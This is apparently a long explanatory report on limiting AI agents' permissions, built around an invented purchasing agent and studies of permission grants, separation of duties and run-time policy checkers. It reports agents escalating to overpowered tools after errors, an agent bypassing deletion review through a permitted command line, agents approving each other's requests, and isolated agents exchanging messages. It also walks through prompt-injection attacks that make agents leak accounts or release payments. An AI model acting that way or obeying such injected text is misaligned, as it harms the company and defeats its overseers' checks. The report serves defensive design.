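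Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The company can list them by using a solver to find the best grant, adding an inequality that excludes it, and solving again. Xu's search listed all the minimal grants for more than 28,000 generated tasks without reaching its computing limit, which suggests that exact answers are practical for real catalogues of permissions.

Taking the narrowest scope at each step also worked well in Xu's test of 23,448 invented workflows, each within one Google interface. It led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. This is consistent with the heavy losses from deciding on the purchasing agent's requests one by one, because Xu's workflows had no forbidden combinations. An early choice could make the grant too large, but it could never rule out a later step.

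### Finding out which tools a task needs

MiniScope and Xu both assume that somebody knows which operations a task requires. The tools an existing agent usually calls are an imperfect guide, because agents sometimes call tools they could do without. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) removes tools in a sandbox and tests whether the agent can still finish. It defines a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, with the rest of the grant unchanged.

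One example is an agent with 47 tools that has to find the cause of a failed software release and file a bug report. With all its tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. This fell to 5% without the tool for reading files in cloud storage, and to 8% without the tool for creating a report. The agent also used a command line, which is a powerful tool, in 31% of its runs, so someone counting past calls would have judged it necessary. Removing it made no clear difference, because the agent could read copies of the same logs in cloud storage.

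Testing an agent with one tool removed at a time can be misleading when two tools do the same job. Neither appears necessary, but the agent fails if both are removed. PRISM therefore also tests grants with many tools missing, and trains a model to predict the results for grants it hasn't tried. These predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4% of the time when the agent kept 20–40% of its tools. A company should test the grant it chooses, since the predictions are least accurate for small grants.

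The researchers used three public benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools, and allowed 512 sandbox runs for each. PRISM grouped similar tasks into roles and gave each role 9.9 tools on average, compared with 45.7 under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool. They carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 prompt injection tests, down from 58.2%. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may find ways around a missing tool more often. The researchers also warn that real tools return a wider range of results than simulated ones, so a tool that seems unnecessary in the sandbox may still be needed outside it.

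This method can undervalue safeguards, as can an administrator who grants only what saves time. A payment goes through with or without the duplicate check, so if the test counted every completed payment as a success, CHECK would have a necessity of zero. To avoid this, the company would have to include duplicate invoices in the test and count paying a duplicate as a failure.

### Why a spare permission is not harmless

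If two permissions, A and B, do the same job, the 0/1 programme should attach the value to the job rather than to each permission. A company might grant both to give the agent a fallback, and adding their values could encourage this by counting the same saving twice. If a 0/1 variable z represents the job, the inequality z ≤ x_A + x_B lets the programme count the value when either permission is granted. Granting both adds no further value, so the small deduction for each permission leads the solver to grant only one.

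Granting both can do harm because many agents use the stronger permission even when the weaker one is enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 invented scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, to change one employee's manager, the agent can use the normal personnel system or overwrite the company database directly. At first, the ordinary tools return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

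The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made agents much more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 more after one ordinary tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed.

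Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. After such training, one model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the requests were harmless and the model was allowed to use every tool. Training models to choose weaker tools worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

A company can't always retrain a model, but it can add labels to the tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They labeled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model on which combining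 the labels with the instruction worked especially well.

| Information given to the agent | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the share in the first column but mostly delayed the choice of a powerful tool. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then switched to a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The agent retried more often when it had both the labels and the instruction. Notes in the same format about response times didn't reduce the use of powerful tools on any model, so the reduction came from the information about power rather than the extra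 text.

The labels don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. This also means agents may follow a false label, so the labels have to come from a source that outsiders can't alter.

Even with both measures, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. It could not have done so if the company had granted only the ordinary tools. However, an agent without a fallback may stop when its one tool fails permanently, and somebody then has to step in. Withholding a tool that can overwrite a whole database is usually worth that interruption.

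### Where the values come from and how mistakes show

The purchasing agent's permissions are valued in hours of staff time saved, which a company could estimate by timing the work the agent would take over. But a single task can need several permissions. Answering a supplier's email takes both MAIL and SEND, so any division of the time saved between them is arbitrary. It is more accurate to give each task its own variable and value, and to count that value only if every permission the task needs is granted. The invented case avoids this complication by assuming that the permissions' values add up.

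A company can usually spot mistakes in the values during daily work. If it sets a value too low, it may refuse a permission that employees need, and they will complain or ask for exceptions. If it sets a value too high, it will see in the agent's records that the agent hardly uses the permission. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging permission-limiting systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. A company needs the same measurements to correct its values. It can detect an unnecessary safety rule in the same way, because the rule blocks legitimate work.

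A missing safety rule gives no such sign. The agent does its work, nobody complains and the total looks better. Maximising hours also makes this mistake more likely to matter, because the solver picks the most useful grant that the written rules allow, and a dangerous combination is often useful. If the company had forgotten the rule against {VENDOR, PAY}, the solver would have chosen the 19-hour grant that contains that pair. If it had forgotten that PAY requires CHECK, the solver would have dropped CHECK and kept PAY, because of the deduction for each permission.

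Correcting only one mistake can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose the company learned that suppliers can write in the accounts but not that they can read notes on the portal. The solver would then choose {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR, DRAFT} at 12 hours, which is one hour more than the safe grant but can leak the accounts. Before accepting a new answer, the company should check what the agent could do by combining each permission the solver has added with the rest. An unexpected gain in hours is a particularly good reason to look for a missing rule.

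## Dividing permissions between agents or sessions

The best single grant saves the company 17 hours a week and leaves employees to read the mailbox and create vendor records. Those two jobs take another six hours, but an agent that releases payments cannot safely do either. The company could instead use two agents: a reader with MAIL and VENDOR, and a payer with LEDGER, SEND, DRAFT, CHECK and PAY. Together they hold all seven permissions and save 23 hours.

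Each agent is safe on its own. A hidden instruction in an email can steer the reader agent, which can write notes that suppliers see on the portal. But the reader agent has no confidential figures to publish and cannot release money. The payer agent sees the accounts, emails outsiders and releases payments, but it never opens the mailbox and cannot create vendors.

### The vendor record between the two agents

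Before paying a supplier, the payer has to look up the supplier's record, which the reader may have written. The 17-hour grant was safe only if the accounts contained no text by outsiders, but the reader can now copy an outsider's words into a record's notes. Suppose someone posing as a new supplier sends an email with hidden text asking for a list of unpaid invoices. The reader copies the text into the notes, and the payer later opens the record, follows the instruction and emails the list.

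This record makes three of the four minimal unsafe sets possible again. A request for figures in a note completes {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND}, and a request for money completes {MAIL, PAY}. {VENDOR, PAY} needs no note, because the reader may create a fictitious vendor and the payer may pay it. The fourth set, {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}, stays harmless as long as the payer passes nothing back to the reader, because the reader would need the payer's figures to publish them on the portal.

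The closure algorithm can detect this if the company lists each agent's abilities separately and adds rules for what passes between them. Here, if the reader is *steered* and has VENDOR, the payer becomes *steered*, and if the reader has VENDOR and the payer has PAY, the result is *loss*. Pooling the agents' abilities, as in Spera's theorem, is simpler, but it would reject every division of the seven permissions, no matter how little the agents could communicate.

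Dividing permissions between two sessions of one agent has the same weakness. Meta's Rule of Two suggests starting a new session, which clears the model's context, but the vendor record is still there when the next session opens it.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

The company can replace the notes with a form. The reader enters a company registration number, a name, an email address and a bank account number, then picks the currency and payment terms from lists. The payer sees only a vendor number, the currency and the terms. When it pays or writes to the vendor, ordinary software fills in the name, account and address. Hiding the name matters because an attacker could put an instruction there too.

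The form keeps an outsider's instructions away from the payer. It also stops the leak through the portal, because the reader can no longer write notes. But it can't verify that an entry is true, so a correctly formatted account number may still belong to a thief.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a similar restriction on an agent that controls a computer. The agent had to submit each action as a structured request, with an operation from a fixed list and arguments of set types. Of the 18 working attacks that fitted this format, four still got through. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a correctly formatted request can still be harmful.

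The form makes the system less flexible. If a supplier asks the company to hold a payment until it has replaced faulty goods, the form has no field for the request, so an employee has to handle it. Conversations also become harder, because replies to the payer's emails arrive in a mailbox it cannot read. A second form could help. The reader would enter a vendor number, an invoice number and one of a few standard questions, and the payer could then tell suppliers when the company will pay a bill, which no single agent could do safely. The payer's answer goes to the address on the vendor's record, so the worst result of a false enquiry is that a genuine supplier receives a payment date it didn't ask for.

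### Confirming each new vendor

Fixed fields don't prevent invented vendors or false bank details, so an employee should confirm each new record before the payer can use it. The employee checks that the vendor exists, that it doesn't already have a record and that the bank account belongs to it. If the employee calls the vendor, the phone number should come from an independent source, because an attacker may have supplied the number in the email.

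| What could go wrong | Do fixed fields prevent it? | Does confirmation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A note makes the payer email the accounts to an outsider | Yes | Only if the employee spots the note |
| A note makes the payer release money | Yes | Only if the employee spots the note |
| The reader creates a vendor that does not exist | No | Yes |
| The reader enters a thief's bank account for a real supplier | No | Yes, if the employee checks with the supplier |

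If the company adds ten vendors a week and each check takes six minutes, confirmation takes an hour a week and the two agents save a net 22 hours. If each check takes 12 minutes, confirmation takes as much time as VENDOR saves. Employees might as well create the records themselves in that case and leave the reader with only MAIL. The agents would still save 21 hours, and the reader would write nothing that the payer reads.

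The confirmation must apply only to the record that the employee saw. Otherwise the reader, or anyone else who can edit the record, could change the bank account afterwards. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that solves this problem for build files, which contain commands for a computer to run. It stores a digital fingerprint of the file that a person approved, and any edit cancels the approval. Jing tested an early version of the system that checked the description of an approved action but not the file it would run. Two of seven live attempts to change the file after approval deleted their target. Once the system compared the file's exact contents, none of the seven ran. Jing also had to make each approval valid only once, because an attacker could reuse an old one.

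### Separation of duties

Companies divided work in this way long before they had AI agents. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described separation of duties as a main defence against fraud and error in commercial computing. In their purchasing example, different people should authorise an order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could pay for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson accepted that the defence fails if these people conspire.

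Computer systems often enforce the principle through mutually exclusive roles. A role is a named group of permissions, such as "vendor clerk", and two roles are mutually exclusive if the same person may not hold both. In 1997, Richard Kuhn worked out conditions under which such exclusions are safe.

Checking that everyone obeys the exclusions is easy, but verifying that the exclusions achieve the separation is much harder. Suppose a payment takes many steps and several roles can perform each one. The exclusions fail if one person could hold a role for every step without holding an excluded pair. Finding such a combination of roles is the same hard problem as finding one safe grant that covers every step of a task. Ninghui Li, Mahesh Tripunitara and Ziad Bizri proved in 2007 that verifying that exclusions achieve a separation is coNP-complete. The difficulty doesn't matter with two agents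 and seven permissions, but a large company could confirm that every employee obeys the exclusions without detecting that one of them can still make a payment alone.

L3M applies the principle more strictly than the purchasing company does. It forbids whoever produces an effect from authorising it, and any process that reads private data from sending it. The payer would break the second rule because it has both LEDGER and SEND. To comply, the company could move SEND to a third agent that receives only a vendor number, an invoice number and a payment date. If an instruction got past the form to the payer, the payer could still misdirect money but could no longer email the accounts to anyone.

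### Measured benefits and costs

Jing measures the effect of separating duties on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, an ordinary program rather than a language model, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The attacks in the table are 117 disguised requests, such as deleting a protected file by writing its location in an unusual form.

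| Arrangement | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last improvement came entirely from the sandbox, so the separation of duties explains only part of the fall to 7.7%. That figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In the real sandbox, five of 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

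The 11.1% is six of 54 harmless tasks. The gate refused none of them, but it allowed the agent to write in folders that the sandbox had closed, so tasks failed at the sandbox. The purchasing company would have a similar problem if the reader's form accepted currencies that the payer's software could not pay in. Jing's tests used one computer and did not cover agents that conspire.

### Mapping how agents influence one another

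A company can inspect the link between two agents by hand, but with hundreds of agents it needs a map of which ones can influence which others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes such a map. Under this approach, an agent's effective autonomy includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

The map starts with a tree of the company's resources, arranged like folders on a computer. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest folder that contains both. The top folder, which holds the whole company, has depth 0. Two resources that share only the top folder are therefore 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four. Parisel multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are.

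An arrow runs from agent A to agent B if two conditions are met. First, A can write something that B can read, or the two can message each other, which Parisel treats as influence in both directions. Second, the greatest distance between their relevant resources is at least a threshold, θ. When the link is a shared file or record, the relevant resources are those A can write and those B can read.

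The vendor records connect the reader to the payer, but whether the arrow appears depends on where the company files them, even though the reader can do the same harm either way. Parisel's example uses a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75 and a threshold of about 0.219. If the vendor records belong to the purchasing division and the accounts to the finance division, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875, which is above the threshold, so the arrow appears. If both belong to one office within the finance division, the distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't.

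Parisel leaves the threshold θ to whoever is responsible for the security policy. A list of the distances between sensitive resources can guide the choice, and the company should record its reasons, but no formula gives the right value. In Parisel's example, a genuine link falls below the threshold and so produces no arrow. A company with only a few agents can avoid missing such links by setting θ to zero, which turns every link into an arrow, and examining each one. The distance also doesn't reflect what an agent does with a resource, so reading a file and deleting it count the same. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful.

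### Counting the routes to an outcome

A required confirmation is useless if an agent can reach the same outcome without it. If DRAFT let the payer type in any bank account number, the payer could bypass the employee's check on vendor records by sending money to an unconfirmed account. DRAFT should therefore accept only the account numbers of confirmed vendors.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps by listing the smallest groups of participants (people or agents) that can bring about a given outcome by any route. When DRAFT is restricted, paying an invented vendor requires the reader, the payer and a mistaken employee. The payer can do it alone if it can choose any account number.

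The researchers applied this to 13 configurations of three coding agents, checking which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, were possible in each. The configurations' names were a poor guide to what the agents could do. OpenCode's "Plan" mode blocks the main agent's usual editing tool, but the agent could still reach the same 537 outcomes on its own as in the ordinary mode, because it still had a command line. Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line in its "Plan" mode, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

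In its approval modes, OpenAI's Codex sends certain deletion commands to a reviewer. The agent could avoid this review by opening a permitted command line and typing the same command there, where Codex did not check it. It could then delete files inside the project on its own, but deleting files outside the project took a second participant because the sandbox still protected them.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Each of OpenCode's helper agents could do everything the main agent could, so every helper was one more agent that could cause harm alone. Chen and colleagues call this replication. They distinguish it from separation, in which an outcome requires the extra participant. If the purchasing company started another payer to clear a backlog, it would replicate authority.

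The count depends on finding every route, and missing one makes a system look more separated than it is. The method also gives a reviewer who accepts everything the same weight as a careful one.

### Dividing a plan automatically

Software can also choose where to divide the work. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) outlines a greedy method that takes the steps of a plan in order and adds each one to the current agent's work. If adding a step would complete a forbidden combination, the method closes the current permission grant and starts a new one with that step.

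Suppose the plan is to read the mailbox, create a vendor, look up the accounts, draft a payment, check for duplicates, pay, and email the supplier. The method puts MAIL and VENDOR in one grant. Adding LEDGER would complete the unsafe set {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}, so the method puts LEDGER in a new grant, which can safely hold all the remaining permissions. These two grants are the same as those of the reader and the payer.

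The order of the steps matters, and the method ignores safeguards. If the plan is to look up the accounts, draft a payment, check for duplicates, read the mailbox for late corrections and then pay, the first four steps fit in one grant. Adding PAY to that grant would complete {MAIL, PAY}, so PAY gets a separate grant, without LEDGER, DRAFT or CHECK. The company would have to compare each new grant with its list of requirements.

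Dividing the plan does not stop agents from passing information through files. Hegelich and colleagues therefore attach to each file a record of how far to trust its contents, whether they are confidential and what its writer had done. An agent that reads the file inherits the record. If one agent copies a secret into a file and a second agent reads it, the second agent can't send anything over the network until someone removes the secret or authorises its release. This rule would be too strict for the payer, which would need authorisation for every email after reading the accounts.

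The researchers tested these records on 12 five-step attacks and 12 harmless sequences, and all 24 decisions were correct. A policy that judged each call separately missed four attacks, including one in which a secret passed between two agents through a notes file. A cruder rule, which stopped agents from changing files or running programs once they had read anything untrusted, blocked every attack but also ten of the harmless sequences. The perfect score is weak evidence because the researchers wrote the cases and tested only a few. They did not test the greedy division and give only a short proof sketch for it.

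### Agents that approve one another's requests

To save the hour that employees spend on confirmations, the company might let a third agent approve new vendors. But this might undo the separation, because the approving agent has to read the record and perhaps the supplier's documents. An attacker who deceived the reading agent can try the same text on the approving agent, and it may well work again if both run on the same model.

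According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through one another. Parisel's map includes a test for this, which raises a warning if an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it, even when neither has excessive permissions of its own. Chen and colleagues' count would not reveal the problem, because the approving agent would be counted as one more necessary participant.

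Telling a model to ask for approval is not enough either. Jing gave three models this instruction and presented each with 59 disguised attacks. Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These totals count an attack as let through even if the model asked for approval, because an agent working without an independent reviewer may end up granting its own request. They therefore don't measure how often the models acted without asking.

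A useful approver relies on information the requesting agent cannot change. For a new vendor, the approver could be an employee who phones the vendor or a program that compares the vendor's bank account details with the bank's records. An agent could still prepare the file for the employee, as long as the agent's opinion doesn't count as confirmation.

The company also has to test whether its agents are separate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. One simple test is to email the supplier mailbox a distinctive, harmless phrase, ask the reader agent to process it, and then search everything the payer agent reads, including shared folders and any memory that lasts between sessions. If the phrase turns up, the agents have a connection that the form does not control.

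## Checking combinations while the agent runs

A fixed grant has to be safe for everything an agent could do with its permissions, even things it would rarely do. The company cannot safely give one agent MAIL, LEDGER and SEND, because an outsider's email could make the agent send out the accounts. But these permissions do no harm in a session where nothing from the accounts reaches an outgoing message. For example, the agent could answer a question about a delivery address and then look up this week's bills without any confidential figure leaving the company, but a fixed grant rules out this session too.

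A program that compares each call with what the agent has already read can tell such sessions apart. The company could then grant all seven permissions, worth 23 hours a week instead of 17, and have the program refuse individual calls. It would lose some of the extra hours whenever the program refused a harmless call.

### Two sessions with the same permissions

To follow data through a session, the checker labels the data itself as well as the permissions. Three rules are enough to cover {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND}:

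- Text from the supplier mailbox gets the label "untrusted", and anything from the accounts gets the label "confidential".
- Whatever the agent writes gets every label on anything it has read so far in the session.
- The checker refuses to send data outside the company if the data has both labels.

The second rule is crude because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced a particular sentence of its output. The third rule is less strict than ToolGuardian's, which blocks all outgoing data once an agent has read something confidential.

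| Step | Permitted session | Labels afterwards | Blocked session | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee asks the agent to answer a supplier and then draft this week's payments | None | An employee asks the agent to answer a supplier | None |
| 2 | MAIL returns a question about the delivery address | Untrusted | MAIL returns a question about a bill, with a hidden request for a list of all unpaid bills | Untrusted |
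| 3 | SEND: the agent replies with the address. Allowed | Untrusted | LEDGER returns the unpaid bills | Untrusted, confidential |
| 4 | LEDGER returns the bills that are due | Untrusted, confidential | SEND: the agent tries to email the list. Refused | Untrusted, confidential |
| 5 | DRAFT: the agent drafts the payments. Allowed, because drafts stay inside the company | Untrusted, confidential | – | – |

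Both agents use MAIL, LEDGER and SEND, and only the order differs. The checker does not have to recognise the hidden request or work out whether the agent obeyed it. But it would also refuse a reply telling a genuine supplier when the company will pay its bill, because that reply would have the same two labels.

The company's other unsafe sets need similar rules. For {MAIL, PAY}, the checker refuses a payment if the agent has read untrusted text. For {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}, it treats the notes on a vendor record as outgoing data, because suppliers can read them on the portal. For {VENDOR, PAY}, it has to label each vendor record the agent creates, keep that label after the session ends, and refuse payments to the vendor until an employee confirms the record.

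### When the agent leaves out a step

A session's history also matters for safeguards. Granting CHECK with PAY meets the company's requirement but doesn't ensure that the agent runs the duplicate check on a particular invoice.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this problem with a matched pair of runs. An agent investigating a failed software release is permitted to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected version. In the safe run, it does all three in that order. In the unsafe run, it skips the review, so customers receive unreviewed code. Because the permissions and the final call are the same in both runs, a fixed list of permitted calls must either allow that call in both or block it in both, which is wrong for one of them.

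In this system, the user first approves a structured description of the task. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the states that must never occur, the resources the agent may use and any duties the agent has yet to perform. When the agent changes its plan, for example by adding a subgoal or delegating one, the checker compares the new plan's possible outcomes with this description. It checks each action again just before it takes effect. If the rules or the relevant facts have changed since the approval, work stops until somebody renews the approval.

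The test used 48 pairs of safe and faulty runs. A fixed list let 33 of the 48 faulty runs reach a forbidden state. A check of the final state caught those 33, but only after the harm. The full system stopped all 48 faulty runs, 38 of them before any action that needed protection. Both the full system and the fixed list completed all 48 safe runs, so the extra safety did not reduce useful work in this test.

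A simpler check of the agent's full history and remaining plan also prevented every forbidden state, but it let 11 faulty runs finish. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined subtasks without the necessary evidence. Zhu and Wang wrote the runs in a fixed vocabulary, and no language model chose the actions. The results confirm that the rules work as intended, but don't show how often they would obstruct a real agent.

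### Datalog rules over a graph of past events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that stores the history as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow to each later event that may depend on it. Everything in a model's context has an arrow to whatever the model writes next. When several agents work at once, the graph separates events that could have influenced a call from events that only happened earlier.

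The company writes its rules in Datalog, the language of if-then rules that can also compute a closure. But the rules now apply to events that have happened, not to everything the permissions make possible. In words, the rules for the blocked session are:

- An event is untrusted if it brings in an outsider's text or depends on an untrusted event.
- An event is confidential if it returns the accounts or depends on a confidential event.
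- Refuse an action if it sends data outside, is untrusted and is confidential.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so a label follows the data through any number of steps. FORGE pauses each action until the graph contains everything the action may depend on, then applies the rules to the action, the agent's identity and the history. If any rule refuses the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it, and gives the agent the reason. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the company's default.

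FORGE's rules can also contain "not", so the company can refuse PAY unless the history contains a CHECK result for the same invoice. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on a group of agents that study drug side effects and need approval before they query a government database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it, and their answers were correct in every trial. When FORGE refused a query, the agent asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average trial time from 59.4 seconds to 67.3.

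The most direct comparison with a fixed set of tools uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. A language model picked the fixed set for each task before the agent started. In every row of the table, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
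|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Fixed list of tools for the task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, checking labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The whole-context policy, which comes from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. In many of these tasks, the agent has to read such text before it can act. The argument policy is more selective. It allows an action only if the user requested that kind of action and the recipient or target comes from the user's request or another trusted source. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the checker identifies that file and blocks the deletion of any other.

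Run-time checks can be more restrictive than a fixed set. In the tests without attacks, the fixed list lowered task success by about 10 percentage points, the argument policy by 21 and the whole-context policy by 50. The argument policy's advantage was security, since it reduced effective attacks from 3.1% to 0.2%. The fixed list had an advantage over a lasting grant because the language model could pick different tools for every task. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer one might recover from more refusals.

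For the purchasing company, a check on all seven permissions would do as well as the fixed 17-hour grant only if it let through at least 17/23, or 74%, of the work. The agent completed 75% as many tasks under the argument policy as with the reminder alone, and 40% as many under the whole-context policy. Those weren't purchasing tasks, but the results suggest that the check's gain over the fixed grant could be small or negative.

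Enforcement can also improve task success when the rules catch the agent's own mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues took two companies' written customer-service policies from another benchmark, translated them into Datalog, and tested three models, including GPT-5.2. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When an action was refused, the agent could use the reason given to correct itself.

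Incorrect rules still block useful work. When a language model translated the airline's policy five times, two translations did as well as the hand-written rules on three test tasks, but another blocked all five attempts at a legitimate cancellation. The main error was requiring a recognised reason for every cancellation, when the airline required one only for cancellations based on travel insurance. For each translation, the same model had judged a set of recorded decisions. All five translations matched its judgements, so that check did not reveal the error.

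### ChainCaps and budgets of permitted destinations

A label such as "confidential" doesn't say where data may go. The company's auditors may receive the accounts, for example, but its suppliers may not. In the system of Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, every value, such as an email or a summary, carries a budget, which is the set of destinations and uses still open to it. When a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the new budget is

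B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's results may have, and ∩ keeps only the uses found in every set. Before a call sends or changes anything, the checker finds the values that contributed to the call's arguments. It allows the call only if each value's budget includes that use.

Suppose the accounts may go to employees, payment drafts and auditors, while supplier emails may go to employees, payment drafts and suppliers. A note based on both may go only to employees and payment drafts. Summarising or reformatting the note cannot add destinations, because each new version keeps only those allowed for all its sources. Jiang and colleagues prove that a call can run only if its use of the data was permitted for every original source, unless somebody specially authorises a release. The checker also tracks the permitted uses of the agent's whole context,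 because what the model writes may depend on anything in it.

Budgets express differences between destinations compactly. With ten destinations, a company would need 1,024 labels to distinguish every possible set of destinations, but a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

However, a budget cannot express the rule in the two sessions, which refuses outgoing data only if it is both confidential and untrusted. If a budget allows both the accounts and the emails to go to suppliers, it also allows any mixture of the two. To stop the mixture, the company would have to forbid sending either the accounts or the emails, even alone. Forbidding the accounts would prevent the 17-hour agent from telling suppliers when they will be paid, even though those messages are safe because that agent never reads the mailbox. A list of forbidden pairs of permissions has the same weakness.

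Jiang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, running each three times. ChainCaps cut the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 25.2–67.8%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the rates don't apply to ordinary office work.

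These results depend on good labels. In ChainCaps, somebody has to write a manifest for each tool stating what its data may be used for and what the tool can do. A separate test compared manifests written to three standards.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

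Naive manifests made the agent less safe and less useful, since a budget can be wide enough to let data escape or narrow enough to block legitimate work. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test may have included as few as 11 attacks (90.9% is 10/11 and 27.3% is 3/11). But the checklist recovered most of the difference, which is encouraging for a company without specialists.

### FAVA and the constraint solver

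Rules about order are common in practice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents in public projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about sequence, such as running tests before committing a change. Over 40% had nested conditions. FAVA tries to turn such instructions into constraints automatically:

1. A language model reads the task, the instructions and the record of the run. It lists the purpose, protected data, actions, duties and destinations, with evidence for each.
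2. An ordinary program turns this list into a permission graph, with arrows for the movement of data and for steps that depend on earlier ones.
3. Before each action that has an effect, a constraint solver called Z3 looks for a way to grant the action without breaking a rule.
4. If there is none, FAVA blocks the action and reports the path through the graph that causes the violation.

The solver uses two kinds of true-or-false variable. H[v, ℓ] is true if step v has label ℓ, and A[v, c] is true if step v receives capability c. In the blocked session, let v be the email to the supplier. Labels spread along the arrows, so H[v, untrusted] and H[v, confidential] are both true. Sending the email requires A[v, send outside] to be true as well. The company's rule forbids all three from being true at once, so the constraints have no solution and FAVA blocks the email.

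Safeguards use a different form of constraint. For example, A[v, pay] ⇒ Seen(check passed, v) means that a step may release a payment only if an earlier step recorded a successful duplicate check. The graph grows as new events occur, and the solver runs again before the next action. The median solving time was 0.8 milliseconds, but preparing the initial list and graph took 18.9 seconds on average.

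Zhang and colleagues report that FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It stopped 98.9% of the harmful cases but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. The results on the separate test sets show a more serious problem.

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench (instructions for coding agents) | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety (office and computer tasks) | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
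| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

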